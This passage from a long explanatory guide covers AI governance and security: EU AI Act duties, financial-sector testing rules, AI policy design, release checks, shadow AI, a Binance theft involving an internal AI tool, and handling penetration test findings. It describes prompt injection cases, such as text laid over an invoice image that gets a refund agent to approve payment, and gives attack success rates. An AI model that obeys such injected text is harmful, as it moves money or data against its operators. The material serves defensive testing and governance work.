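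Article 17 applies to providers, roughly the companies that develop a high-risk system and put it into use under their own name. A provider must have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reports. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 17*, lists 13 items, the last of which is an accountability framework "setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for all the others.

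The table of eight duties for the refund assistant would be a reasonable start on such a framework for the CV ranker, but it has no rows for dealing with authorities, keeping records or managing resources, all of which Article 17 covers. The article also doesn't require a single accountable person for each item, so the retailer could arguably comply by writing "security, ML and compliance" beside testing, even if each team then waited for the other two to do it.

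Smaller providers can meet Article 17 with simpler arrangements, as long as these protect people to the required level. Banks and other financial institutions can rely largely on the governance rules they already follow, but their arrangements must still cover risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

Companies that want more detail have two places to look. Spain's AI supervisor devotes about seven pages to the accountability framework in AESIA's *Quality management system guideline*. There is also a draft European standard, prEN 18286, which turns Article 17 into controls that a company can implement and audit. The law firm CMS, in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, explains that companies following the final version will get a presumption of conformity once the EU has cited it officially. (The firm has no connection with the US health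 agency of the same name.)

If the retailer buys the CV ranker from another company, it is a deployer and has fewer duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". This should rule out giving the job to a junior recruiter who can see that the rankings are wrong but cannot override them.

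A deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and must tell the provider and the authorities. Somebody therefore needs the power to switch off the CV ranker. Article 26 does not specify who, and preserves the deployer's freedom "to organise its own resources and activities". The deployer could reasonably choose the head of recruitment or the security analyst on duty.

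High-risk systems already in use when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The Act's preamble treats a significant change as much the same as a "substantial modification", which is roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Rewording a prompt would probably not count, but moving the CV ranker to a new model might, since an upgrade can change which injections work. Compliance staff could hardly judge this without the ML team's test results, and a retailer that launches its ranker in November 2027 would need a way to do so every time the model changes.

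### Testing

Article 15 of the AI Act, which has the same start dates, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must withstand outsiders who try to change how they are used, what they produce or how well they work. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack. The list doesn't name prompt injection, but it includes inputs designed to make a model err, and a CV with a hidden instruction fits that description well.

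The article requires only that security measures be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so it does not seem to demand perfect resistance. If 2% of hidden instructions get past the CV ranker's defences, the provider has a fair case that its measures are appropriate when a recruiter reads every CV, but a much weaker one when the software rejects people on its own. The article also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which would cover an applicant who innocently pastes a job advert into a CV and confuses the model.

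In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One difficulty is visible in the text of Article 15, which requires the European Commission to encourage ways to measure accuracy and robustness, but requires providers to declare only accuracy in the instructions for use. A retailer buying a CV ranker would have to ask how often attacks on it succeed.

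NIST's framework has similar provisions but is not legally binding. Under its Measure function, organisations evaluate and document a system's security, and show before deployment that the residual risk is within their tolerance. It also calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. A security engineer or an ML engineer from another product could assess the refund assistant. ETSI requires developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

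Three older sets of rules are more definite about how often to test:

- The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its abbreviation is DORA, but it has nothing to do with the DORA research on software delivery. It requires most firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year.
- New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, 23 NYCRR Part 500, requires a penetration test at least once a year.
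- PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires a penetration test at least every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change. It binds companies through their contracts with banks and card networks. The refund assistant could fall under it if it handles card numbers or can affect the security of systems that do.

An ML team that releases two or three times a week ships over a hundred versions between yearly tests, and the tester attacks only one of them. PCI DSS partly deals with this by requiring a new test after a significant change, but somebody still has to decide whether a new prompt or model is significant.

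US banks used to have a further reason to test models, because supervisory guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, called for models to be challenged by people who had not built them. On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance.

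A bank's statistical model for credit scoring therefore falls within the new guidance, but its LLM assistant does not. The regulators said they would ask banks about their use of generative AI and agents, but that request was still only planned on 9 July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). In the meantime, each bank chooses its controls through its own governance, according to a footnote quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI. Many large banks already have a team that validates models, which would be the natural place to send an LLM application, but the guidance doesn't require them to send it there.

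### Acting on findings

The European DORA, the New York regulation and PCI DSS all require companies to deal with the weaknesses that testers find. None of them specifies what this duty involves for a weakness like prompt injection, which engineers can reduce but may never eliminate.

DORA has the strictest wording. Firms must have procedures to "prioritise, classify and remedy all issues revealed" by tests, and must check that all weaknesses are "fully addressed". Suppose an insurer runs a claims assistant built like the refund assistant, and testers report that text in a photograph can steer it. If "fully addressed" means eliminated, the insurer can't comply while the assistant reads photographs. It can comply if the phrase means reducing the risk, testing again and making a decision about what remains. The more lenient reading seems more likely, because DORA's detailed technical rules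 require firms to keep an inventory of the residual risks they have accepted, with reasons, and to review these risks at least once a year. That inventory would have little purpose if firms had to eliminate every weakness.

New York's regulation requires companies to "timely remediate vulnerabilities", prioritizing those that pose the most risk. A company could probably meet this requirement for an injection finding if "remediate" includes reducing the likelihood or effect of an attack, but the New York regulation gives the company less to rely on than DORA does. The New York regulation expressly lets a CISO approve substitutes for multi-factor login or some kinds of encryption, but it has no such provision for remediation.

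The New York rules also require the company's most senior executive and its CISO to personally sign a statement every April that the company materially complied during the previous year. If it did not, they must identify where it fell short and give a timetable for fixing it. A CISO with an open injection finding has to decide which statement to sign, and it is hard to write a timetable for a problem with no known fix. In an October 2024 letter on AI, the regulator added no new requirements but made clear that companies should use the existing regulation to manage AI risks.

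PCI DSS requires companies to correct "exploitable vulnerabilities and security weaknesses" found in a penetration test, according to their own assessment of the risk, and to repeat the test to verify the corrections. Repeating the test works poorly when the correction is a reworded prompt, because failed attacks can't prove that the next one will fail. It works much better for a change in permissions, because a tester can confirm that the assistant's account no longer has any route to card numbers. The company can then argue that the injection is no longer exploitable in any way that matters to the standard. PCI DSS protects card data, so a fraudulent refund that exposed none would mainly be the retailer's problem.

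PCI DSS also has the clearest provision for problems that can't be fixed. A company that can't meet a requirement because of "legitimate and documented technical or business constraints" may use compensating controls, which are other measures that reduce the risk enough. The company must document these controls, and an assessor reviews them. The lack of a complete fix for prompt injection looks like a legitimate technical constraint, but a sceptical assessor could reply that the retailer chose to connect an LLM to card data and could meet the requirement by disconnecting it.

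The AI Act is more flexible about high-risk systems. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable", so a weakness can remain if the provider can defend that judgement. If the provider has reason to think that a system breaks the Act's requirements, it must correct the system immediately, or withdraw, disable or recall it, under Article 20. With the CV ranker, a company may therefore accept a risk that falls mostly on job applicants, who have no part in the decision. The company must defend that judgement by reference to the applicants' rights, not just its own potential losses.

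### Laws for the largest AI developers

Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. These laws don't apply to a retailer that uses such a model, though the retailer may benefit from the documents that developers must publish.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier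 developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### Which texts bind, and who chooses the team

| Text | Is it binding? | Who chooses the responsible team? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless a contract requires it | The organisation |
| ETSI TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 | No, unless a contract requires them | The organisation, though ETSI assigns duties to developers, operators and data custodians |
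| EU AI Act, Articles 15, 17 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | The organisation, though overseers need competence and authority |
| DORA (EU finance) | Yes | Partly the organisation: the board has ultimate responsibility, and most firms need an independent control function for technology risk |
| 23 NYCRR Part 500 (New York finance) | Yes | Partly the organisation: it must have a CISO, who signs the yearly statement with the top executive |
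| PCI DSS | Yes, by contract | Partly the organisation: a CISO or another executive with security knowledge must be in charge of security |
| SR 26-2 (US banks) | No, and it excludes generative AI | The bank |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Yes, for large frontier developers | Mostly the developer, though Illinois requires independent auditors |

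## What does a joint policy for safe AI use contain?

Laws and standards mostly let companies choose which team is responsible, so a company has to record its choices, usually in an AI policy. Security, engineering and compliance staff write a joint policy together, because each group working alone can easily write rules that only another group could carry out.

The published *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for approval, so an auditor can tell which sentences to check. Capita's *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* (2025), from a British outsourcing company, is a public statement of commitments, such as building security into AI projects from the design stage. An auditor would need more detailed rules to test anyone's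 work against that commitment, and Capita may well keep such rules internally.

### Nine parts of a policy

The table below shows how the retailer could divide the work, again assuming it has a committee and a named owner for each system.

| Part of the policy | Who drafts it | Who enforces it | Evidence that staff follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of systems and tools | Compliance, from entries by each risk owner | DevOps, by refusing to connect unlisted systems | Invoices and network logs reveal no unlisted AI |
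| Permitted data, by class | Compliance | Security | Attempts to upload fake customer records fail |
| Risk tiers | Compliance and the ML team | The committee | A second reviewer puts a sample of systems in the same tiers |
| Tests before release | ML team for accuracy, security for attacks | DevOps | Each release has passing results for that exact version |
| Logging | Security, with compliance on retention | DevOps | Staff can find a planted test prompt in the logs |
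| Supplier terms | Compliance, with questions from security | Purchasing, by withholding payment | Signed terms match the settings in use |
| Exceptions | Compliance | DevOps, by blocking releases after expiry | No exception is past its date |
| Incident reporting | Security | Each risk owner | Drills show how long a report takes to arrive |
| Retirement | DevOps and the ML team | Security, by closing accounts | The old system's keys no longer work |

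Compliance drafts much of this policy but can enforce very little of it, because DevOps and security run the pipelines, networks and accounts. For each rule, compliance staff should therefore ask which setting or check will enforce it.

### The register and the risk tiers

A register lists the AI systems that a company builds and the AI tools that its staff may use. *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, a standard from the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, allows the ministry's software teams to use only AI tools that it has approved on its Technology Register and configured according to published guidance. Configuration matters because the same chatbot can be acceptable with one setting and unacceptable with another, such as one that lets the supplier train on what staff type.

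A register also has to be precise about what the company has approved. In reply to an official information request, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation (2025) listed its approved tools as Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Anthropic, Gemini and Napkin AI. Anthropic is a company with several products, so an employee can't tell from that entry whether a free personal account counts. The ministry's internal records may be more specific.

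For the refund assistant, a useful entry would name the risk owner, the model version, the classes of data the assistant reads, the tools it can call and the accounts those tools run under. It would also give the date of the last attack test and the person who can switch off payments. The ML team can't copy all of this from the model's documentation. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed the research and found that existing documentation standards often leave out security. Appel cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models examined had a model card, the standard summary of what a model is for and how it performs. Fewer than 20% of the cards had a completed section on risks and limitations. Appel proposes adding a security section to these documents, which would help buyers, but until suppliers do so, the retailer has to gather the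 missing information itself.

A company may not need new software for any of this. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* includes a workbook for risks and treatments, but lets teams keep an existing risk register if it tracks risks, mitigations and owners well enough. It also warns that an AI system has no "final version" to validate, so someone has to keep the entries up to date.

Risk tiers determine how much work each system needs. The US General Services Administration (GSA) says its oversight committee writes the scoring guide and handles the intake of new uses. GSA's *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) puts AI features embedded in existing software in its highest-numbered tier, together with high-impact applications such as matching faces for logins to government services. This grouping seems odd, because a feature that suggests meeting times is also embedded in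 existing software but needs far less testing than face matching. A company would probably do better to record where a feature came from and how much harm it could do in separate columns.

The retailer could use three tiers. The low tier would cover tools that handle only public information, and the middle tier would cover tools that read customer data but leave every action to a person. The high-risk tier would cover any tool that can act alone or that affects people's money, jobs or health. The refund assistant would therefore be high-risk under the retailer's policy, even though it is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act.

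### Data, logs and suppliers

The rules on data depend on first deciding which data is sensitive. DWP's *Information Security Policy* requires staff to classify all information assets and record them in a central register. The retailer might have four classes: public, internal, customer and payment data. Its AI policy could then state, in one line per tool, which classes the tool may receive.

Approval of an AI tool for one purpose can gradually turn into approval for everything. In *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, Great Gu, the CISO for China at the consumer health company Haleon, gives the example of a tool that a company approves for internal productivity but not for customer complaints or health information. Gu says the company has to build this distinction into its access controls and monitoring as well as write it down, or staff may quietly use the tool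 for other purposes.

Gu also points out that companies tend to treat AI conversations as technical logs, although they can contain personal data, trade secrets and health records. For the refund assistant, security wants to keep every receipt and reply because an investigator may need to reconstruct an attack months later, but compliance wants to delete them quickly because receipts can show names, addresses and part of a card number. One compromise would be to keep full conversations for 30 days and a shorter record of tool calls and amounts for a year. Gu would have the privacy team define what needs protection and why, and the security team help decide how to protect it.

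Gu adds several questions to the usual review of a supplier's certificates and encryption. The company should ask whether the supplier trains on the company's data, how long it keeps prompts, and whether it isolates each customer's data from other customers' data. The company should also ask whether the supplier deletes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent documents in a search index, when the company deletes the documents.

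DWP applies similar rules to its suppliers. The 2025 version of DWP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* has a separate annex for suppliers and their subcontractors. DWP's *Cloud computing security policy* requires cloud providers to disclose AI and requires a separate RACI chart for each cloud service. The retailer should probably also ask suppliers for notice before they change the model, so it can repeat its attack tests.

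### Exceptions, incidents and retirement

Some teams will have a good reason to break a rule. DWP has a formal process for these exceptions, which requires a business justification, a risk assessment and approval. It treats a departure from any of its mandatory security standards as a departure from the policy, so the same process applies to both.

An exception also needs an expiry date. Suppose the retailer lets the ML team release a prompt before Christmas with only half the usual attack tests. If the exception ends on 10 January, the team has to finish the tests by then or ask the head of online retail to sign again. Without a date, the shortened testing could easily become normal. The policy itself can expire too. GSA (2026) signed its current AI directive on 11 March 2026, and it expires on 30 March 2029. In an earlier compliance plan, GSA also committed to reviewing its AI policy every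 year.

Staff need one address for reporting anything odd and a short list of examples, such as a strange refund, customer data pasted into the wrong tool, or an AI tool installed from an advertisement. Legal deadlines for notifying regulators vary, so compliance should keep a list of them and take part in the first assessment of each report.

The steps for retiring an AI system are easy to forget because nothing visibly breaks when a team skips them. If the retailer replaces the refund assistant but leaves the old refund account open, anyone who finds its key may still be able to send money. The DevOps team should close the accounts, revoke the keys, remove the search index and delete stored conversations at the end of their retention period. Someone then has to try the old key to confirm that it no longer works.

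### Turning a rule into a network control

"No customer data in unapproved tools" is a sensible rule, but an employee in a hurry may forget it. The retailer can support the rule with three measures that work in different ways.

A network block stops company computers from reaching unapproved AI sites. Security usually runs it through a web filter or a cloud access security broker, a service that checks traffic between staff and online software. The block is quick to set up, but it misses anything the filter doesn't recognise, including a new chatbot or an AI feature inside an approved program. It also doesn't affect an employee's own phone.

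A data-loss prevention (DLP) rule inspects the text that someone pastes or uploads instead of where it is going. Software on the laptop or the network looks for customer data, such as a 16-digit number that passes the checksum for card numbers. It would miss a description like "the woman in Leeds who returned the red coat twice", which could still identify a customer.

Even a rule that rarely flags harmless text can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 2,000 staff each paste text into a website 20 times a day, and ten of those 40,000 pastes contain customer data. A rule that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will produce about 208 alerts a day, of which only one in 26 will be real. An analyst would soon stop reading them. A better design might show the employee a warning with a link to the approved tool, and alert the analyst only to repeated attempts or large uploads.

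The third measure is an approved alternative for the link to lead to. The IT or ML team provides a chatbot that staff reach through their company login, under a contract that bars training on customer data. Compliance specifies which classes of data it may receive. Security could test the whole arrangement every month by trying to paste a fake customer's record into ten unapproved sites. The result would be much better evidence that the policy works than forms confirming that employees have read it.

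### Turning a rule into a release check

"High-risk systems are tested before release" can become a check in the automated release pipeline. For Thursday's new prompt, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The pipeline looks up the refund assistant in the register and reads its tier, which is high.
2. It calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the prompt, the model version or the list of tools.
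3. It looks for test results with the same fingerprint. Results for last week's prompt do not count.
4. It compares the results with the agreed limits, for example at least 98% of ordinary receipts read correctly and no payment above £200 in any attack.
5. If the prompt passes, the pipeline releases it. If it fails, the pipeline stops unless the register holds an exception that has not expired.
6. It records the outcome, with the name of anyone who approved an exception.

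The ML team writes the accuracy tests, security writes the attack tests, and DevOps maintains the release check. No team should be able to change the check's limits alone, because an engineer could then lower one just to get a release out.

The number of attacks matters. If 300 attacks all fail, the earlier formula for repeated attempts makes that decent evidence that the true success rate is below 1%, but only for similar attacks. Adrian Sanabria, an expert quoted in IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), recommends automating these tests and running them "on every deployment, complete with regression testing". Regression testing repeats old attacks to check that repaired weaknesses haven't returned. Sanabria also warns that a company needs to do a lot of custom work before such tests are useful.

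Somebody also has to choose the limits. Jeff Brown, another IANS expert, says the most common governance gap IANS sees is the lack of a defined risk appetite, meaning how much risk the company is willing to bear. DWP requires a documented and approved risk appetite for cloud services. A phrase such as "low appetite for fraud" doesn't help an engineer who has to put a number in step 4.

The check can still miss changes that don't pass through the pipeline. A supplier might update a model without changing its name, or someone might edit the prompt in an online control panel. Running the same tests on the live version every night would catch some of these changes.

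### Policy and practice at 113 organisations

Most companies have the documents but not the controls. The figures below, from the IANS survey of 113 CISOs that linked clear ownership with optimism, show what the CISOs' organisations had in place. The row labels are simplified.

| Measure | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone AI policy | 66% |
| Aligning with NIST's AI risk framework | 61% |
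| Register of approved AI tools | 60% |
| Web filtering or a similar block on unauthorised AI | 56% |
| Prompt logging and monitoring | 31% |
| Regular review of device or network logs for AI use | 29% |
| DLP rules for AI | 28% |
| Periodic recheck of the AI inventory | 23% |
| Injection detection and defences | 19% |
| AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing | 16% |
| Output filters or similar limits on responses | 15% |

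The earlier figure of 71% with no adversarial testing comes from the same survey, in which 37% said such testing wasn't currently a priority.

If 66% of companies have a policy and 71% have done no adversarial testing, at least 37% must have a policy but no such testing. Similarly, at least 35% have a policy but no prompt logging. If every company that rechecks its inventory also keeps a register, then fewer than two in five companies with a register recheck it periodically, and the other registers may be out of date.

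The sharpest drop in the table is between web filtering at 56% and prompt logging at 31%. One team can largely set up the four measures above the drop by itself, while many of those below it need continuing work and often a second team. For instance, a security analyst reading prompt logs needs to know what normal use of the refund assistant looks like. This would fit the general problem of divided knowledge, though IANS offers the simpler explanation that AI arrived before the rules and that the controls are still catching up. Asking the same companies again in a year would help to separate the two explanations, because the lower figures should rise quickly if the cause is only a delay.

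The gap may also be somewhat smaller than it looks. A company that only uses an office assistant from Microsoft has less to test than one that builds its own agents, and some companies may put their AI rules in a general security policy. But 74% of the organisations' AI environments pull in data from outside sources through plug-ins, MCP servers or similar connections, so few could say their AI is isolated. With 113 respondents, each figure could be off by up to about nine points, which is too little to remove the gap.

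### Shadow AI

Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use without the organisation's approval or knowledge. Cobalt, a penetration testing company, surveyed 450 security leaders and practitioners. It reports that 19% of organisations had confirmed an AI security incident, and that shadow AI caused 44% of these incidents. In the typical case Cobalt describes, a marketing manager pastes confidential financial figures into a public chatbot to get a quick summary.

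If each respondent represents one organisation, about 86 organisations had an incident. If each had only one, shadow AI would account for roughly 38 of the incidents. That is enough to conclude the problem is common, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a little over half. The 44% figure is also not evidence that unapproved tools are more dangerous than approved ones. If unapproved tools made up 44% of all AI use and were equally risky, they would cause 44% of the incidents. The figure may also be too low, because a company is less likely to notice an incident in a tool it doesn't know about.

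Companies disagree about whether to block these tools or offer approved ones. The case for blocking is that it takes effect within a day and protects data while the company decides what to allow. It also stops people from breaking a rule by accident. But staff who find AI useful may switch to their own phones, where the company has no filter or logs. A ban may also discourage harmless use. The chief executive of the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, writes in its *Internal AI use policy* (2025) that one risk is staff lacking the confidence to use AI because they "aren't clear how to do that responsibly".

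DWP tried both approaches. Civil Service World's *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools* reports that it banned public AI tools and later reversed the ban. Under the new policy, staff with a business need could use approved tools and any online AI tool they could reach from a DWP device. They needed a governance board's approval to process personal or sensitive data or to use non-public DWP code.

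If staff may use any tool the web filter doesn't block, whoever maintains the filter in effect decides which tools the department permits for ordinary work. A new chatbot that the filter doesn't yet recognise would be allowed by default. The rule is easy for staff to follow, since they can just try the site, but the security team has to keep the filter current and may end up judging which tools are useful, which is a decision for managers.

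There is little evidence on which approach works better. DWP's reversal suggests that a large and cautious organisation no longer thought the ban was worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether leaks rose or fell afterwards. Cobalt's 44% doesn't distinguish companies that block tools from companies that supply them. A retailer could run its own comparison by giving half of its departments an approved chatbot three months before the other half and counting visits to unapproved AI sites in both. It would need to review its network logs, which only 29% of the organisations in the IANS survey do regularly, and send staff an anonymous questionnaire to estimate AI use on personal phones.

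Until someone publishes such a comparison, it seems sensible to supply a good tool first and then block the alternatives for customer data, so that employees who meet a block can do the same work somewhere safer. Approved tools still need attention, because Microsoft 365 Copilot was approved at many of the companies that EchoLeak could have affected.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of the company's AI tools to reach its engineers' computers. Binance published an initial report on 3 November. Its conclusions are preliminary, and the company has hired independent experts to review them, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

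The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets tried to set up an AI coding assistant. The engineer clicked a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords and keys, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they offered a second engineer a fake job. The interview assignment contained malicious code, which the engineer ran on a work computer.

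On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to compromise the machines of two wallet engineers, one of them the victim from June. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that on the June victim's machine they found a token, a stored credential that let its holder put new programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later, they used it to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from the wallets, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

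Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, blames "vibe coding", which means writing software by describing it to an AI, on fairly weak evidence. The coding assistant gave the engineer a reason to install Homebrew, but the tampered program was Homebrew itself, which engineers install for many other reasons. The internal tool used in October is a better reason to call this an AI incident. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, considers it the only new element. He told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the other steps were conventional and that "none of it required a model."

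Neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains what the internal tool was for, what it had permission to do or how it helped the attackers. The attackers may have tricked a model into misusing its access, or they may have used a tool that could already run commands on other computers. Defences against injection might have helped in the first case, but only tighter permissions would have helped in the second. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits either explanation.

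Several parts of a policy apply to such a tool whichever explanation is right, and the most important is probably the risk tier. A tool that can reach the computers of people who control payments belongs in the highest tier, though companies may be tempted to put internal tools in a low one because no customer sees them. The retailer should therefore set tiers by what a system's accounts can reach. It would also need a list of those accounts. In the IANS survey, only 21% of organisations kept a dedicated inventory of accounts used by software, and 14% included them in access reviews.

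The theft is also relevant to how staff install approved tools. A register entry for a coding assistant would not have protected the engineer in June if the engineer still had to search the web for the installer, so the entry should link to a copy that the company has checked. Segal says that nobody should run unknown code on a work computer, and recommends a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. Segal also describes the deployment permission as too broad. For the refund assistant, the equivalent precaution would be requiring a second person's approval before any new program can reach the payment service.

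Logging might have helped during the nine days between the use of the AI tool and the theft, if somebody had been looking for one engineer's account reaching two colleagues' machines. The published reports don't establish whether Binance had such logs, so this is a guess.

Binance suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had created authorisations that moved money outside the normal withdrawal system. According to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), Binance had to build new procedures to revoke them, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. The company froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. A retailer that practises switching off its refund assistant should also check whether money can still leave the refund account by another route.

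Segal's last point is about incident reporting. An engineer who suspects that a job interview was fake has a good reason to stay quiet, because reporting it means admitting to interviewing elsewhere on a company laptop. Segal stressed having no information that this happened at Binance, but suggested that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports in that situation. The same promise would suit shadow AI, since an employee who has pasted customer records into an unapproved chatbot is often the only person who knows.

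## How does a penetration test finding become a decision?

A company that tests its AI systems before release will eventually get a bad result, and someone must decide what to do about it. Kroll's testers found a flaw at the retail client whose refund system resembles the refund assistant. They laid specific text over the image of an invoice, and the agent that validates invoices approved the refund immediately instead of sending it to manual review. Kroll warned that the flaw would have had a significant financial impact if nobody had caught it.

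Kroll doesn't give the wording of the text, how often the attack worked or what the client did about it, so everything after the discovery is invented and set at the retailer with a committee and a named owner. The finding goes through seven steps: agreeing the scope, reproducing the attack, rating its severity, finding the root cause, opening separate tickets, retesting, and closing the finding or accepting the remaining risk.

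*AI security testing*, from the security non-profit OWASP, describes a similar sequence, except that teams calculate the residual risk before they retest. With an LLM, retesting first makes more sense because the calculation needs a success rate that only the retest can provide.

### Agreeing the scope

All three groups need to agree on the scope before the test starts. The security team knows which attacks are likely, the ML team knows which model and prompt are live, and compliance knows whose data the testers may touch. The head of online retail should also take part, as the risk owner.

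The scope has to settle which tools the testers may trick the agent into using, where they may plant attack text, and which model versions count. These questions don't come up in an ordinary web test. TianPan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a post on a personal blog, lists them for companies that pay outsiders to report flaws, but they apply equally to hired testers. For the refund assistant, the scope might let testers upload any image and try to trigger a payment, but only from test accounts and only into a bank account that the retailer controls.

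OWASP recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system, and sending attacks through the same filters. The retailer could run a copy of the assistant that differs only in where the money goes.

OWASP also advises testers to confirm that the controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. If the assistant already approves three of 50 mismatched invoices that contain no hidden text, some of the approvals during the attack would have happened anyway. Those approvals are accuracy errors, which an injection filter won't fix.

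The first risk decision comes at this stage, before any testing. OWASP suggests removing attacks whose success the company would accept, such as getting the refund assistant to write a limerick, but saving them in case the company's circumstances or risk appetite change. Dropping an attack from the test amounts to accepting the risk, which is a good reason to involve the risk owner. OWASP also treats gaps in coverage as findings. If nobody tested PDF invoices, the testers should write that down, or readers may assume that PDFs passed.

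### Reproducing an attack on a model

An engineer who receives a report of SQL injection can usually repeat the attack and get the same result. But an LLM normally picks each token partly at random, so the same malicious invoice may get a refund on one run and go to manual review on the next. One failed attempt to reproduce the attack is therefore weak evidence that the finding is wrong. The tester needs to repeat the attack many times and record how often it works.

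TianPan.co proposes that a report contain the exact input, the model version and configuration, the success rate over at least 20 attempts, and a transcript of at least one full success. Suppose Kroll's client had tried the invoice 50 times and the assistant had approved it 12 times, a success rate of 24%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 37%.

Some bounty programmes set a minimum success rate for reported attacks. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of prompt injection in its safety bounty only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. This threshold probably helps keep the number of reports manageable, but it would be a poor rule for deciding what to repair. An attack that works 24% of the time would miss the minimum, but a fraudster who tried it ten times would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one refund.

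TianPan.co makes the same point with a more dramatic example, in which an agent handles a million tool calls a day and an injection that succeeds 8% of the time leads to 80,000 unauthorised transfers. That figure is correct only if all million calls are attacks. The number of unauthorised transfers depends on the number of attacks, which a retailer usually has to guess.

The settings belong in the record because they can change the result. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives figures for Claude Opus 4.8 with "thinking" on, meaning the model reasons at length before it acts. Attacks succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and thinking off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. An ML team that tested with thinking off could therefore fail to reproduce a finding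 made with it on.

Another setting to record is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate of a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts changed a lot. Without randomness, a prompt would either always work or never work, so repeating it would not help an attacker. Some randomness makes many prompts work occasionally, so an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed.

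A record should also state whether its percentage refers to one attempt or several. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran five kinds of attack on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Its paper *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% with a single attempt to 80% when each attack had 25 attempts.

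### Rating the severity

Microsoft publishes a scale, called a bug bar, that defines which reports about its AI products count as security vulnerabilities and how severe each kind is. The table simplifies some of the scale's entries.

| What the attacker achieves | Rating |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection that steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions on their behalf, without any click | Critical |
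| The same, but the victim has to click at least once | Important |
| Copying a highly confidential or confidential model through its answers | Critical |
| Recovering another user's confidential input | Important |
| Working out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Extracting the system prompt | Not a vulnerability |
| Making the model produce hateful, unfair or otherwise harmful content | In or out of scope, with no severity |

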